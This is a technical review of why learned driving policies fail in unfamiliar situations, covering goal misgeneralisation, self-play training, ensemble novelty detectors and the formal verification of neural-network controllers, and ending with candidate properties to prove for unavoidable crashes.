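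*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives clear examples of *goal misgeneralisation*, a generalisation failure in which a policy skilfully pursues the wrong goal. One policy played a video game in which it had to dodge enemies and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the policy still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds.

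Another policy learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was correct, but it did not determine whether the policy should follow colour or shape. Similarly, a harm-minimising policy that has only ever avoided cars might have learned to avoid large moving objects, metallic objects or objects with wheels, and it would avoid a horse only if it had learned the first of these.

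A little variety in training sometimes greatly reduces the failure. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels was enough. For Merola and colleagues, 2% of the first 6,000 episodes would be 120 emergencies with the free lane on the unusual side, which is easy to arrange. More variety was needed in a maze experiment with a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a gradually larger area around the corner, and the policy kept relying on location until the area was quite large. The designer also has to know which feature to vary.

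Random variation has another weakness, because rare cases hardly affect an average. Suppose the free lane is on the left in 999 of 1,000 training episodes, and steering into an occupied lane loses 100 points. A policy that always steers left loses only 0.1 points per episode on average, so training may never correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training can fail like this when it only approximately maximises the average return. It proposes minimising the worst *regret* instead, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. Always steering left has a regret of 100 when the free lane is on the right, however rarely that happens, so it no longer counts as nearly optimal. In small grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust than random variation, but they did not always find the policy that minimises the worst regret. They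 can also search only the situations that the simulator can produce.

### Small errors that add up

A policy can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. For example, if it steers slightly wide, the next image looks a little different from anything in training, which makes the next action a little worse, and the errors build up. If each decision has a 1% chance of taking the car into an unfamiliar situation, there is a 45% chance of this happening at least once in a six-second episode of sixty decisions.

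Policies that imitate recorded drivers are especially prone to behaving unpredictably in new situations, because good drivers rarely get into the positions the policy would have to recover from. *Shift & Drift* (2026) tested planners of this type by adding random disturbances to the car's movements. When successive disturbances were related, as in a steady crosswind, the planners drifted persistently.

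A policy that learns by trial and error makes mistakes in training and can learn to correct them. This is an advantage for harm-minimising policies, but it depends on the simulated car responding like the real one. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy in one simulator and moved it to another, CARLA, where the steering and acceleration respond in more complicated ways. In training, they randomly made each car respond up to 10% more or less strongly than the policy commanded, and hid the amount from the policy. Without this variation, the car steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress in CARLA. A real car on a wet road could differ from both simulators by more than 10%.

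### Roads and obstacles left out of training

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built an early test of driving on unfamiliar roads. They used several imitation methods to train policies in one CARLA town, then tested them on hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles, none of which the town contains. In earlier studies, policies trained in the same town with two of these methods had succeeded almost every time in a second town. At roundabouts, the two methods reached the destination without an infraction in only 20% and 8% of trials. The second town was evidently too similar to the first to reveal the problem.

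*Fail2Drive*, a more recent benchmark, isolates the cause of each failure. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, made 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. They tested seven published driving models, and the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. A rule-based driver with exact information about the scene lost only 1.8%, so the altered routes were possible to drive. (The researchers had extended its rules to handle them, which makes it a check on the routes and not a fair competitor.)

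Some changes hurt performance much more than others. For the four best models, a combined score fell by an average of 7.2% when they had to slow down for something that looked unfamiliar, 33.6% when they had to steer around something unfamiliar, and 53.6% when the right response was itself unusual, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road. The last result is discouraging for emergency policies, whose whole purpose is to respond in unusual ways.

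Some failures show that a model has learned something other than "avoid obstacles". The driving model PlanT 2.0 passed a set of construction sites with a perfect score, but its score fell to zero when researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign blocking the lane. It had been swerving in response to the cones rather than the blocked lane. It also swerved for a mailbox on the centre line, well clear of its path, probably because a cone would usually be there. Better sensors would not have helped, because PlanT 2.0 already receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator.

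CARLA's graphics are only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the same failures would occur at the same rate on real roads. The models also learned from demonstrations, whereas a policy trained by trial and error would have hit some obstacles and lost points for it. The coin experiments suggest such a policy could still learn a shortcut.

### How far self-play carries

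In *self-play*, copies of one policy control all the traffic, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator, Gigaflow, in which a single network with six million parameters controls up to 150 road users at a time, from lorries to pedestrians. Each copy has its own random weights on the parts of the reward, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each copy receives its own weights but not its neighbours', so it has to cope with whatever they do. Training covered about 9,500 years of driving in under ten days.

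Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best specialist system on each. In nuPlan, which uses situations recorded on real streets, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers attribute none of these to the policy. Nine involved faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four involved simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two involved other vehicles running a red light. In a second benchmark, Waymax, which uses recordings from Waymo, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judge that five of these were avoidable and the policy's fault.

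These results are impressive for a policy that had never trained on human driving. They suggest that smaller networks fail partly from a lack of scale and variety, and that a sufficiently varied training distribution can prepare a policy for streets it was not designed for. The strength of this evidence depends on what in the tests was new to the policy.

| | In training | In the tests |
|---|---|---|
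| Streets | Eight of CARLA's artificial maps, randomly stretched and mirrored | CARLA's artificial maps; real streets in nuPlan and Waymax |
| Other road users | Copies of the policy with random driving styles | Rule-based vehicles and scripted or recorded pedestrians |
| Input | A list of positions and speeds, with simple added noise | The same kind of list, with errors from real sensor data in nuPlan and Waymax |
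| Vehicle | Simulated | Simulated |

The real streets and the rule-based traffic were new to the policy, but the type of input was the same as in training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* notes that earlier self-play driving results had all relied on such lists rather than camera images. A policy with this input can't mistake a shadow for a car, because another program has already identified what is there. *SHRED* (2026) adds that every road user in Gigaflow, including pedestrians, moved according to the same simplified vehicle model. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make claims about real roads until the policy has been transferred to a real car.

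The policy's safety also depends heavily on the other drivers. When cautious copies of the policy made up all the traffic, it drove for 17.5 years, or over 3 million km, between incidents. In the Waymax scenarios, which last roughly 8 to 14 seconds each and total 100 to 170 hours, it had five avoidable collisions, or one every 20 to 34 hours. The comparison is rough, because recorded scenarios probably contain more difficult moments than an ordinary trip, and some of the five collisions involved perception errors or erratic traffic. Still, the 17.5-year figure comes from driving among copies of the same policy, and it would be a mistake to expect anything like it in other traffic.

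*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a smaller self-play experiment. The policy caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but about ten times as many among vehicles that followed a standard set of rules. Further training did not steadily close the gap. The rule-based vehicles drove differently from the copies but were not especially aggressive. The policy trained for about a tenth as long as Gigaflow and without its random driving styles, which Distelzweig and colleagues consider an effective remedy. The experiment therefore shows that self-play alone isn't enough, but it doesn't settle whether adding enough variety would solve the problem.

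Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce the approach with the random styles, using a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. Their networks scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 for driving in CARLA, while Gigaflow scored 92 to 99. The gap overstates the difference in safety. Their better-driving network had a similar number of collisions with vehicles and pedestrians to Gigaflow, and it lost many points because CARLA penalises running red lights and stop signs differently from their reward. It also left the planned route at junctions and stopped halfway round tight bends, which may have been unfamiliar after training on the Tartu map. The networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had far less experience, so it's hard to tell whether the approach is fragile or the attempt was too small.

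Training on a map of the place where the car will drive is a sensible response to this. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) does the same for other cities, using self-play on the new city's map. This adds the new streets to the training distribution, a more modest aim than preparing the policy for streets it was not trained on.

### Can a detector recognise unfamiliar situations?

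Even if nobody can predict what the policy will do in a new situation, a detector could warn that the situation is new. The most common method uses an *ensemble*, which is several networks trained for the same task from different starting weights and often on different samples of the data. The networks all had to learn roughly the same answer for situations with plenty of training data, but their answers for situations with none depend on chance, so they tend to disagree.

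Suppose five networks estimate the return from two actions in an unfamiliar emergency:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −26 | −27 | −25 | −28 | −26 | −26.4 | −28 |
| Swerve | −8 | −30 | −15 | −55 | −12 | −24.0 | −55 |

The estimates for swerving have a standard deviation of 17 points, compared with 1 for braking, which suggests that the networks had little training data on swerving in this situation. Swerving has the better average estimate, but a cautious policy that compares the ensemble's worst estimates for each action will brake.

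Filos and colleagues applied this idea to imitation. Each network k gives the probability q_k that a skilled driver in scene x would follow path y, and the warning signal is the variance across the networks:

u(y) = Var[log q_k(y | x)]

Choosing the path with the best worst-case probability across an ensemble of networks raised the success rate on hills from 70% with a single network to 88%, and at unusual turns from 74% to 87%. At roundabouts it rose from 20% to 42%, so the car still failed at most of them.

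To test the warning signal, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that had ended in a crash and looked at the signal four seconds before each crash. They found that the ensemble's disagreement was useful for predicting the crash, but a single network's probability was not. They propose setting the alarm threshold so that the detector misses no more than a chosen share of such cases. They don't report how often it would raise the alarm on an ordinary drive, which matters because a detector that always raised the alarm would also catch all 50 cases.

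False alarms are a serious problem because ordinary driving is much more common than emergencies. If a detector checks for unfamiliar situations once a second and is wrong one time in a thousand, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. If an unfamiliar emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours, there will be 3,600 false alarms for each such emergency. Reducing them to about four per 1,000 hours would require an error rate of one in a million, and an engineer would need many millions of ordinary images to check that rate.

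Another approach measures how far a new input is from the training data. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (Sikar, 2024) proposes a limit on this distance, beyond which the system must stop or hand over to a person, and illustrates it with a simple image-recognition task. Distance is easy to calculate but only loosely related to danger. An image of a pink lorry may be far from any training image yet need no special response. A picture of a clear road may be almost identical to a training image even though a car is hidden just outside the camera's view.

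Neither method detects a change in how often familiar situations occur. If the next lane is occupied more often at rush hour than it was in training, each image still resembles those from training, so the policy may choose wrongly without any disagreement in the ensemble.

An ensemble also fails when all its members have learned the same shortcut. If five networks each make a dangerous mistake in 10% of unfamiliar scenes, and their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong in one such scene out of 100,000. But if half of each network's mistakes come from a shortcut they share, all five will be wrong in at least 5% of these scenes, and adding more networks with the same shortcut won't help. The coin experiments suggest that shared shortcuts are common, since separate training runs kept producing the same wrong goal.

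Gerstenecker and colleagues tested driving models by blocking the road with a wall, which in most cases carried a full-size photograph of a road. The four best models, which differ in design and sensors, went from nearly perfect scores to zero. One of them drove into the wall even though it had a laser scanner that measures distance. The researchers did not combine the models into an ensemble, but disagreement between them would probably have given little warning.

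So an ensemble can be useful for warning of unfamiliar situations, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a situation is familiar. What the car should do after a warning is a separate problem, because an emergency may leave no time to hand over control to anyone.

### Can other road users anticipate the policy?

People on the road have to predict a car's behaviour from how it moves, using traffic rules and their experience with human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, because nothing in self-play, where a policy trains alongside copies of itself, keeps its driving close to human habits.

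Sisask and colleagues tested this with two cars approaching a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road, where it should give way. Their policy drove both cars without a collision in 63 scenarios, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the give-way line from the policy changed who went first in only one scenario, so the line apparently had almost no influence. The policy had learned a way of sharing the junction that works when it drives both cars. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not brake.

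The same policy was inconsistent with pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed in front of them in 15% and passed behind them in 71%. Passing behind someone avoids a collision if they keep walking, but it could be dangerous if they hesitate or turn back, as people do when a car approaches without slowing down.

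Extra caution does not solve this. Distelzweig and colleagues found that the cautious version of their policy collided slightly more often than the normal one, which they attribute to hesitation in dense traffic. Making policies more human-like could help. They scored their self-play policy at 0.64 for realism and a model trained on human driving at 0.74, on a scale where recorded human traffic scored 0.80 and random driving 0.41. These scores are for ordinary driving, whereas an emergency policy may take over for one second in a thousand hours, so other road users would have almost no chance to get used to it.

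### Are human drivers a fair comparison?

Human drivers aren't perfectly predictable, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a driving policy be. In an emergency, a driver may brake, swerve or do nothing, and nobody can say beforehand which. If a policy leads to fewer and milder injuries than human drivers would, its occasional strange choices may be acceptable.

The available comparisons with human drivers give the policies an advantage. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared their policy's 3 million km between incidents with human rates of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the US and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. These rates differ by a factor of 33 because they cover different roads and count different crashes, so how good the policy looks depends on which one is used. Both also describe driving among other people, whereas the policy drove among cautious copies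 of itself. Kim and colleagues' comparison also favoured the policy, because the human drivers had not practised the emergencies and the policy had.

A fairer test would give people and the policy the same car, the same view and the same short time to react, and would include emergencies that the policy had not trained on. It would compare the worst outcomes as well as the average. It would also have to account for mistakes shared across a fleet. Human drivers make different mistakes in the same situation, so one badly designed junction produces a mixture of crashes and near misses, whereas cars that run the same network share its mistakes. If the network steers towards a certain kind of barrier, every car in the fleet will do so until the developer corrects it, and an average crash rate measured before any car met such a barrier would not reveal the fault.

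## What can be proved about the policy before it drives?

Before any car drives, engineers want to find mistakes that the whole fleet would share. A proof can rule out mistakes that tests miss, but researchers have so far proved only narrow properties of small driving networks, such as a limit on how far fog can shift the steering. None of the proofs described below concerns a policy trained on a graded harm score. It is also hard to decide what to prove about such a policy, because "the car never collides" is false whenever a crash is unavoidable.

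### Inputs, outputs and a forbidden set

A verifier has to determine whether any input in a set X makes the network produce an output in a forbidden set Y. For example, an engineer might want to prove that the policy of Merola and colleagues never makes the car accelerate towards a stopped vehicle. X would then contain all images of a stopped vehicle close ahead, and Y would contain every set of nine estimates in which one of the three accelerating actions has the highest estimate.

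Many methods calculate a range R that is certain to contain every output the network can produce from X. R is usually larger than the true range, because an exact calculation takes too long. There are three possible results:

- R and Y do not overlap, so the property holds for every input in X.
- R lies entirely inside Y, so every input in X violates the property.
- R and Y partly overlap. Some input may violate the property, or the overlap may consist only of outputs that the network never produces.

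The policy is proved safe only if R and Y do not overlap. For methods of this type, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as R lying entirely inside Y. A policy that accelerates for half of the inputs in X would not count as a violation under that definition, so an engineer can't treat "no violation" as proof of safety.

The set of inputs that a proof covers is easy to define for a policy that receives distances and speeds, because the engineer can state a range for each. But nobody can write down the set of all images that show a stopped vehicle. Most studies of image networks instead take one image and let every pixel vary by a small amount. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) that a range wide enough to include the same scene at night would also include images that no camera could produce.

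### A bound worked out by hand

Most of the networks in these studies combine weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, between 0 and 2, and calculates the score for braking minus the score for accelerating as

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The property is that braking never scores lower, so the forbidden set is y < 0.

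*Interval bounds* follow the range of each quantity through the network. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. So y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range overlaps the forbidden set, so it doesn't show whether y can enter that set.

The bound is loose because the calculation combines the lowest value of the first term, which needs x = 0, with the highest value of the second, which needs x = 2. Splitting the inputs at x = 1 removes most of this error:

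| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

In both halves y is at least 0, so braking scores at least as high as accelerating throughout the range. The scores are equal at x = 0, so the car's software must also choose braking in a tie.

*Linear relaxation* gets the same result without splitting, by keeping track of how each quantity depends on x. The first ReLU always has an input of at least zero, so it equals x. The second can be on either side of zero. For an input z that ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line

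u(z − l) / (u − l)

With z = x − 1, l = −1 and u = 1, this line is x/2, so y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. Each such line adds some error, and the errors build up from layer to layer in a deep network.

In *branch and bound*, the program bounds the whole set, discards it if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise splits it and bounds the parts. It repeats this until it has proved the property for every part or found a real violation. Splitting works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 parts, but halving the range of every value in an 84 by 28 pixel colour image gives 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ parts.

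### Why the general problem is hard

A program can also split the problem into cases by whether each ReLU is active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Once the program has fixed which ReLUs are active, the network is a set of linear equations, and a standard optimiser can search it exactly for a violation. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

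*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the problem is *NP-complete*, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. ReLUs make it hard because they can act as switches, so a network can be built to represent a logic puzzle with hundreds of yes-or-no unknowns. In such a network, an input reaches the forbidden output only if it solves the puzzle. Checking a proposed solution takes one run of the network, but finding one, or proving that none exists, may require an enormous search.

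Some networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that at first ignores the ReLUs and solves only the linear equations. It then repairs the ReLUs whose values don't fit, one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. After splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the solver could often determine the state of the rest.

The solver's main test was an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that gives drones turning instructions to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had replaced a lookup table of over two gigabytes with 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together took up less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible instructions, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict". Earlier developers had tested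 the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

*Reluplex* reports results for ten properties. On 42 networks, the solver proved that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property, about the score of that advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more. A third property failed on 35 networks. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the mistake was in the property. The solver also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so even its positive results were not mathematically certain.

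Later tools are faster. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, methods based on bounds scaled better than exact solvers on reinforcement-learning tasks, but the networks were still fully connected and for small control problems.

### From one decision to a whole emergency

Even if every decision has the right property, the car can still crash. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed the same problem in the aircraft networks. A network can correctly advise a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead, but the turn may be too weak or too late, or the advice may change a second later.

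Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all the collision states (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, at the same height) into small cells. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the instruction that leads there. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. A chain of states that reaches that distance is a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

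Researchers testing a neural network that steers a drone away from other aircraft rounded positions, angles and speeds before passing them to the network, which made the number of states finite. They then only had to run the network, not analyse its internal workings, so the method works for any type of network. A proof of safety applies to the rounded system, and a collision found in that system may be caused by the rounding. The researchers therefore made the rounding finer until they found collisions in the original system too. These collisions occurred even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft flying straight ahead. The rounded system was provably safe only with tighter limits on the drone's own speed.

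The same method could work for a braking policy like that of Wang and colleagues, which takes only a few positions and speeds as input. If there are four inputs, each rounded to one of 100 values, there are 100 million cases to run. The method is useless for a policy that takes camera images as input, because there are too many possible images to run.

### Why the bounds loosen with time

*Reachability analysis* usually works forwards. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the actions the network could take in them, and uses a model of the car to calculate every state that could follow. It then repeats these steps from the new set. The policy is safe over the period analysed if none of the sets contains a collision.

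The errors can grow quickly. Suppose a car starts up to 0.2 metres from the centre of its lane, and at every step the policy steers back by half the remaining distance. After ten steps the car is within a fifth of a millimetre of the centre. A simple interval calculation treats the correction as independent of the position. In the first step it combines a position of +0.2 metres with the correction for −0.2 metres, which gives +0.3. The interval grows by half at each step, and after ten steps it extends 11.5 metres to either side, so the calculation can't rule out that the car has left the road.

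Even a method that tracks these links has to enclose each set of states in a shape it can represent. If the true set is a thin diagonal strip, a box around it includes corners that the car can't reach. The next step calculates from those corners as if the car could reach them, so the overestimate grows. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have replaced boxes with more flexible shapes and curves to slow this growth. The methods still depend on highly accurate models of the system, and researchers have mostly demonstrated them on small simulated robots.

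Some of the growth in the range of possible positions comes from uncertainty about other drivers, so a better method cannot remove it. If the car in front may brake at anything from 0 to 8 m/s², its possible positions span 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two. A proof has to cover all of these positions or assume a narrower range of behaviour from other drivers.

Another option is to test closely spaced cases and prove that nothing can go wrong between them. Suppose the car is tested at initial gaps half a metre apart, every test ends with at least 1 metre to spare, and the final margin can't change by more than 2 metres for each metre of initial gap. Every untested gap between these is within 0.25 metres of a tested one, so the car always has at least half a metre to spare. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method of this kind that estimates the rate of change from samples.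 But if a policy switches abruptly between braking and swerving, there may be no such limit, and an estimate from samples could easily miss the one gap at which the car swerves.

### Rules about time and barriers

*Signal temporal logic* is a notation for properties of a whole drive. It adds two main operators to ordinary logic, □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", each with a time window. For example,

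□[0,6] (d ≥ 0.5)

means that the distance d to the nearest object stays at or above half a metre for six seconds. "Whenever a warning arrives, the car brakes within 0.3 seconds" becomes

□[0,6] (warning ⇒ ◇[0,0.3] brake)

The notation also gives every drive a *robustness* value, which measures by how much the drive satisfies or breaks the rule. For the distance rule, this is the smallest value that d − 0.5 reaches, so a drive whose closest approach to anything is 0.2 metres scores −0.3. Manganaris and colleagues describe work that builds a network to calculate this value from the starting state. An ordinary verifier can then search for starting states that give a negative value.

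A *barrier certificate* avoids following the states through time. It is a function B that is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, together with a proof that the system can't cross from one side to the other. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v, with maximum braking a, one candidate is

B = v²/(2a) − d

B is the car's stopping distance minus its distance to a stationary obstacle. While the car brakes fully, both distances shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. A policy that always brakes fully before B reaches zero therefore never hits the obstacle. At 20 m/s, with braking at 8 m/s², the car must start braking at least 25 metres from the obstacle. A policy that decides ten times a second needs another 2 metres, because a coasting car travels that far between decisions.

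The engineer then only has to prove that each single decision is right, meaning that the network brakes fully in every state near the barrier. B is hard to find because there is rarely a simple formula for it once other vehicles and steering are involved, so researchers often train a second network to act as the certificate. Manganaris and colleagues warn that a trained certificate may not have the required property everywhere, so it needs its own proof. Engineers can also enforce a certificate while the car drives, instead of proving in advance that the policy respects it.

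*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates the safe region directly. It treats driving as a game against an opponent who always does the worst possible thing, and finds the states from which the car can still stay safe. The standard method uses a grid over all the quantities that describe the state. With 100 values for each, four quantities need 10⁸ grid points and eight need 10¹⁶, so the method quickly becomes impractical in traffic. Researchers can approximate the result with a neural network, but the approximation alone doesn't prove that the region is safe.

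### Guarantees with a probability attached

If proving the property for every input isn't feasible, an engineer can try to bound the fraction of inputs that violate it. For example, a calculation might show that at most 0.1% of the inputs in X make the car accelerate. Marzari and colleagues describe several methods for this and note that some early ones rely on restrictive assumptions about noise.

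Other methods map the unsafe inputs. On one aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method found the whole unsafe region in 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method found 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. Engineers can use the sampled map to decide where to add training, but it misses almost a tenth of the unsafe region, so they can't use it to prove that the rest of the inputs are safe.

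The meaning of a figure like 0.1% depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose X covers gaps from 5 to 15 metres, all equally likely, and every violation lies below 6 metres. Gaps below 6 metres make up a tenth of the range, so 1% of the inputs there are violations. If half of all real emergencies begin at those gaps, the true rate is 0.5%, five times the calculated rate.

Small violation rates also add up over an emergency. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in sixty independent decisions is about 6%. In practice successive images are very similar, so violations would tend to come in runs. Fewer emergencies would then include violations, but those that did would be more dangerous. Statistical tests of whole drives avoid the need to convert from per-decision rates, but they require very many drives.

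### What has been verified for driving?

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed policies that turn sensor data into driving plans in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They found that formal verification of these large networks is much less developed than benchmark testing. Most of the public research they cover reports better scores but offers no guarantee.

Ghalan and colleagues provide one of the few recent results for a camera policy. They used imitation learning to train four networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The networks controlled only the steering of a simulated car, which drove at 32 km/h on a highway or an urban main road. For each road, one network was trained in clear conditions and the other in clear weather, fog, night and low sun.

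To define a set of inputs, Ghalan and colleagues took a clear image and, for example, a foggy one from exactly the same position, and considered every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The thousands of pixels then depend on a single number, s. The verifier, a linear-relaxation method called CROWN, split the range of s into 16 pieces and bounded the steering in each. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% above the limit.

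The property is that, averaged over a lap, fog never shifts the network's steering by more than 0.84° from its steering on the clear images. A steady error of that size would move the car to the edge of its lane in 1.85 seconds. The researchers chose that time to fit the highway laps on which cars began to leave their lane, then used the same time for the other road. Each bar of results took a few minutes to compute on one graphics card.

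On the highway, the proofs and the test drives agreed in all six cases with fog, darkness or low sun. The results for the urban road were more mixed:

| Network trained on | Condition | Test drive | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | Left its lane | Failed |
| Clear only | Night | Left its lane | Failed |
| Clear only | Low sun | Left its lane | Failed |
| All four conditions | Fog | Stayed in lane | Failed |
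| All four conditions | Night | Stayed in lane | Failed |
| All four conditions | Low sun | Stayed in lane | Succeeded |

In the two cases where the car stayed in its lane but the proof failed, the network does violate the property. The proof allows the fog to change from one position to the next, and the researchers found patterns of fog and darkness that push the average error about 20% over the limit. It is unclear whether such patterns could occur on a road.

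The proof limits only the average steering error, so it does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. If the car steered 2° too far left for half the lap and 2° too far right for the other half, the average error would be zero, but the car would leave its lane. Ghalan and colleagues use the average because a limit on the error for the worst image ruled out networks that drove well. The one successful proof on the urban road was for a car that used its entire 67-centimetre margin.

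The clear-only network's failures also cast doubt on whether average error predicts lane keeping. In full fog its average error was only 69% of the limit, yet the car left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the error at a fog strength of 0.41, which was just over the limit. But the laps used full fog, so something the average does not measure must have caused the failures. Once the car began to drift, it may have seen the road from positions that the stored images do not include.

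The closest result to a harm-minimising policy is older and involves a model car. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, used reinforcement learning to train small networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car through corridors with right-angled bends. The networks gained 10 points for each step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. A small penalty for sharp steering also made them easier to verify. The property to be verified was that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any start within a 20-centimetre strip.

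The verifier could handle networks with two layers of 128 neurons and about 40 laser distance measurements, while the car's real scanner takes 1,081. Only about a tenth of the computing time went on the network, and most went on the model of the car and its scanner, because a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls and the verifier has to follow both possibilities.

Ivanov and colleagues then ran the networks on the real car. With all reflective surfaces covered, about 90% of runs were safe. The rest crashed because the scanner returned wrong distances. More runs crashed when the surfaces were uncovered. These crashes do not contradict the proofs, which assumed that the scanner measures correctly.

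Some work described as "verification" is testing. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for regulators who can't see inside a policy. The regulator writes rules in signal temporal logic, records sample runs and calculates their robustness values, which measure how strongly each run satisfies or violates a rule. One experiment used 100 runs of a policy that plays the racing game *Mario Kart*, and another used a small wheeled robot. Retraining the policies in response to the results raised the share of runs that satisfied a rule by an average of 43.8% across six rules, but the worst violation became milder for only three of those rules. The precise rules make this a better test than counting crashes, but the results cover only the recorded runs.

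These networks are all much smaller than an ordinary image-recognition network. A ResNet-18, which Merola and colleagues use to process each camera image, has about 2.3 million ReLUs at the usual image size, over twenty times as many as the largest steering network. Their policy processes four images at a time and makes up to sixty decisions in a row during an emergency.

### What to prove when a crash is unavoidable

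"Never collide" is a reasonable property to verify for aircraft that start 60,000 feet apart. But an emergency driving policy may take over when a collision is already certain, as in roughly 56% of the test cases of Wang and colleagues. A verifier would return such a case as a violation, even though no policy could have avoided the collision. For the same reason, a barrier certificate against collisions can't cover a car that can no longer avoid one.

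None of the verification studies above deals with this problem, but there are several candidates for a better property:

| Property | What the proof needs to model |
|---|---|
| No collision wherever one is avoidable | Tyre grip and limits on what others do |
| No impact above a fixed speed | The same, plus the speed of each impact |
| Never more harm than full braking | The harm of the policy's crash and of the braking crash |
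| Harm within a set margin of the minimum | The harm of every possible manoeuvre |

Proving that the car avoids every avoidable collision does not require a harm function. An engineer would first calculate the states from which some manoeuvre avoids a collision, then prove that the policy avoids one from every such state. The result depends on what the engineer assumes other drivers can do. If an oncoming car can swerve at any moment, almost no state on a two-way road is safe, so the engineer has to assume some limit on its behaviour. The proof also does not cover unavoidable crashes, which are the reason for having a graded harm function.

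A fixed limit on impact speed covers those crashes but can't suit every road. In the emergency described at the start, full braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road still ends in an impact at about 16 km/h. On a wet road where both cars manage only 5 m/s², the impact is at about 22 km/h. A limit of 20 km/h is therefore easy to meet on the dry road but impossible to meet by braking on the wet one.

Comparing the policy with full braking adjusts for this, because the standard becomes easier when the road is worse. The property is

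H(policy, s) ≤ H(full braking, s) for every starting state s in the set

where H is the harm that results. It resembles the property of Ghalan and colleagues, which also compares the network's output with a reference. Full braking follows a simple formula, so the verifier still has only one network to analyse.

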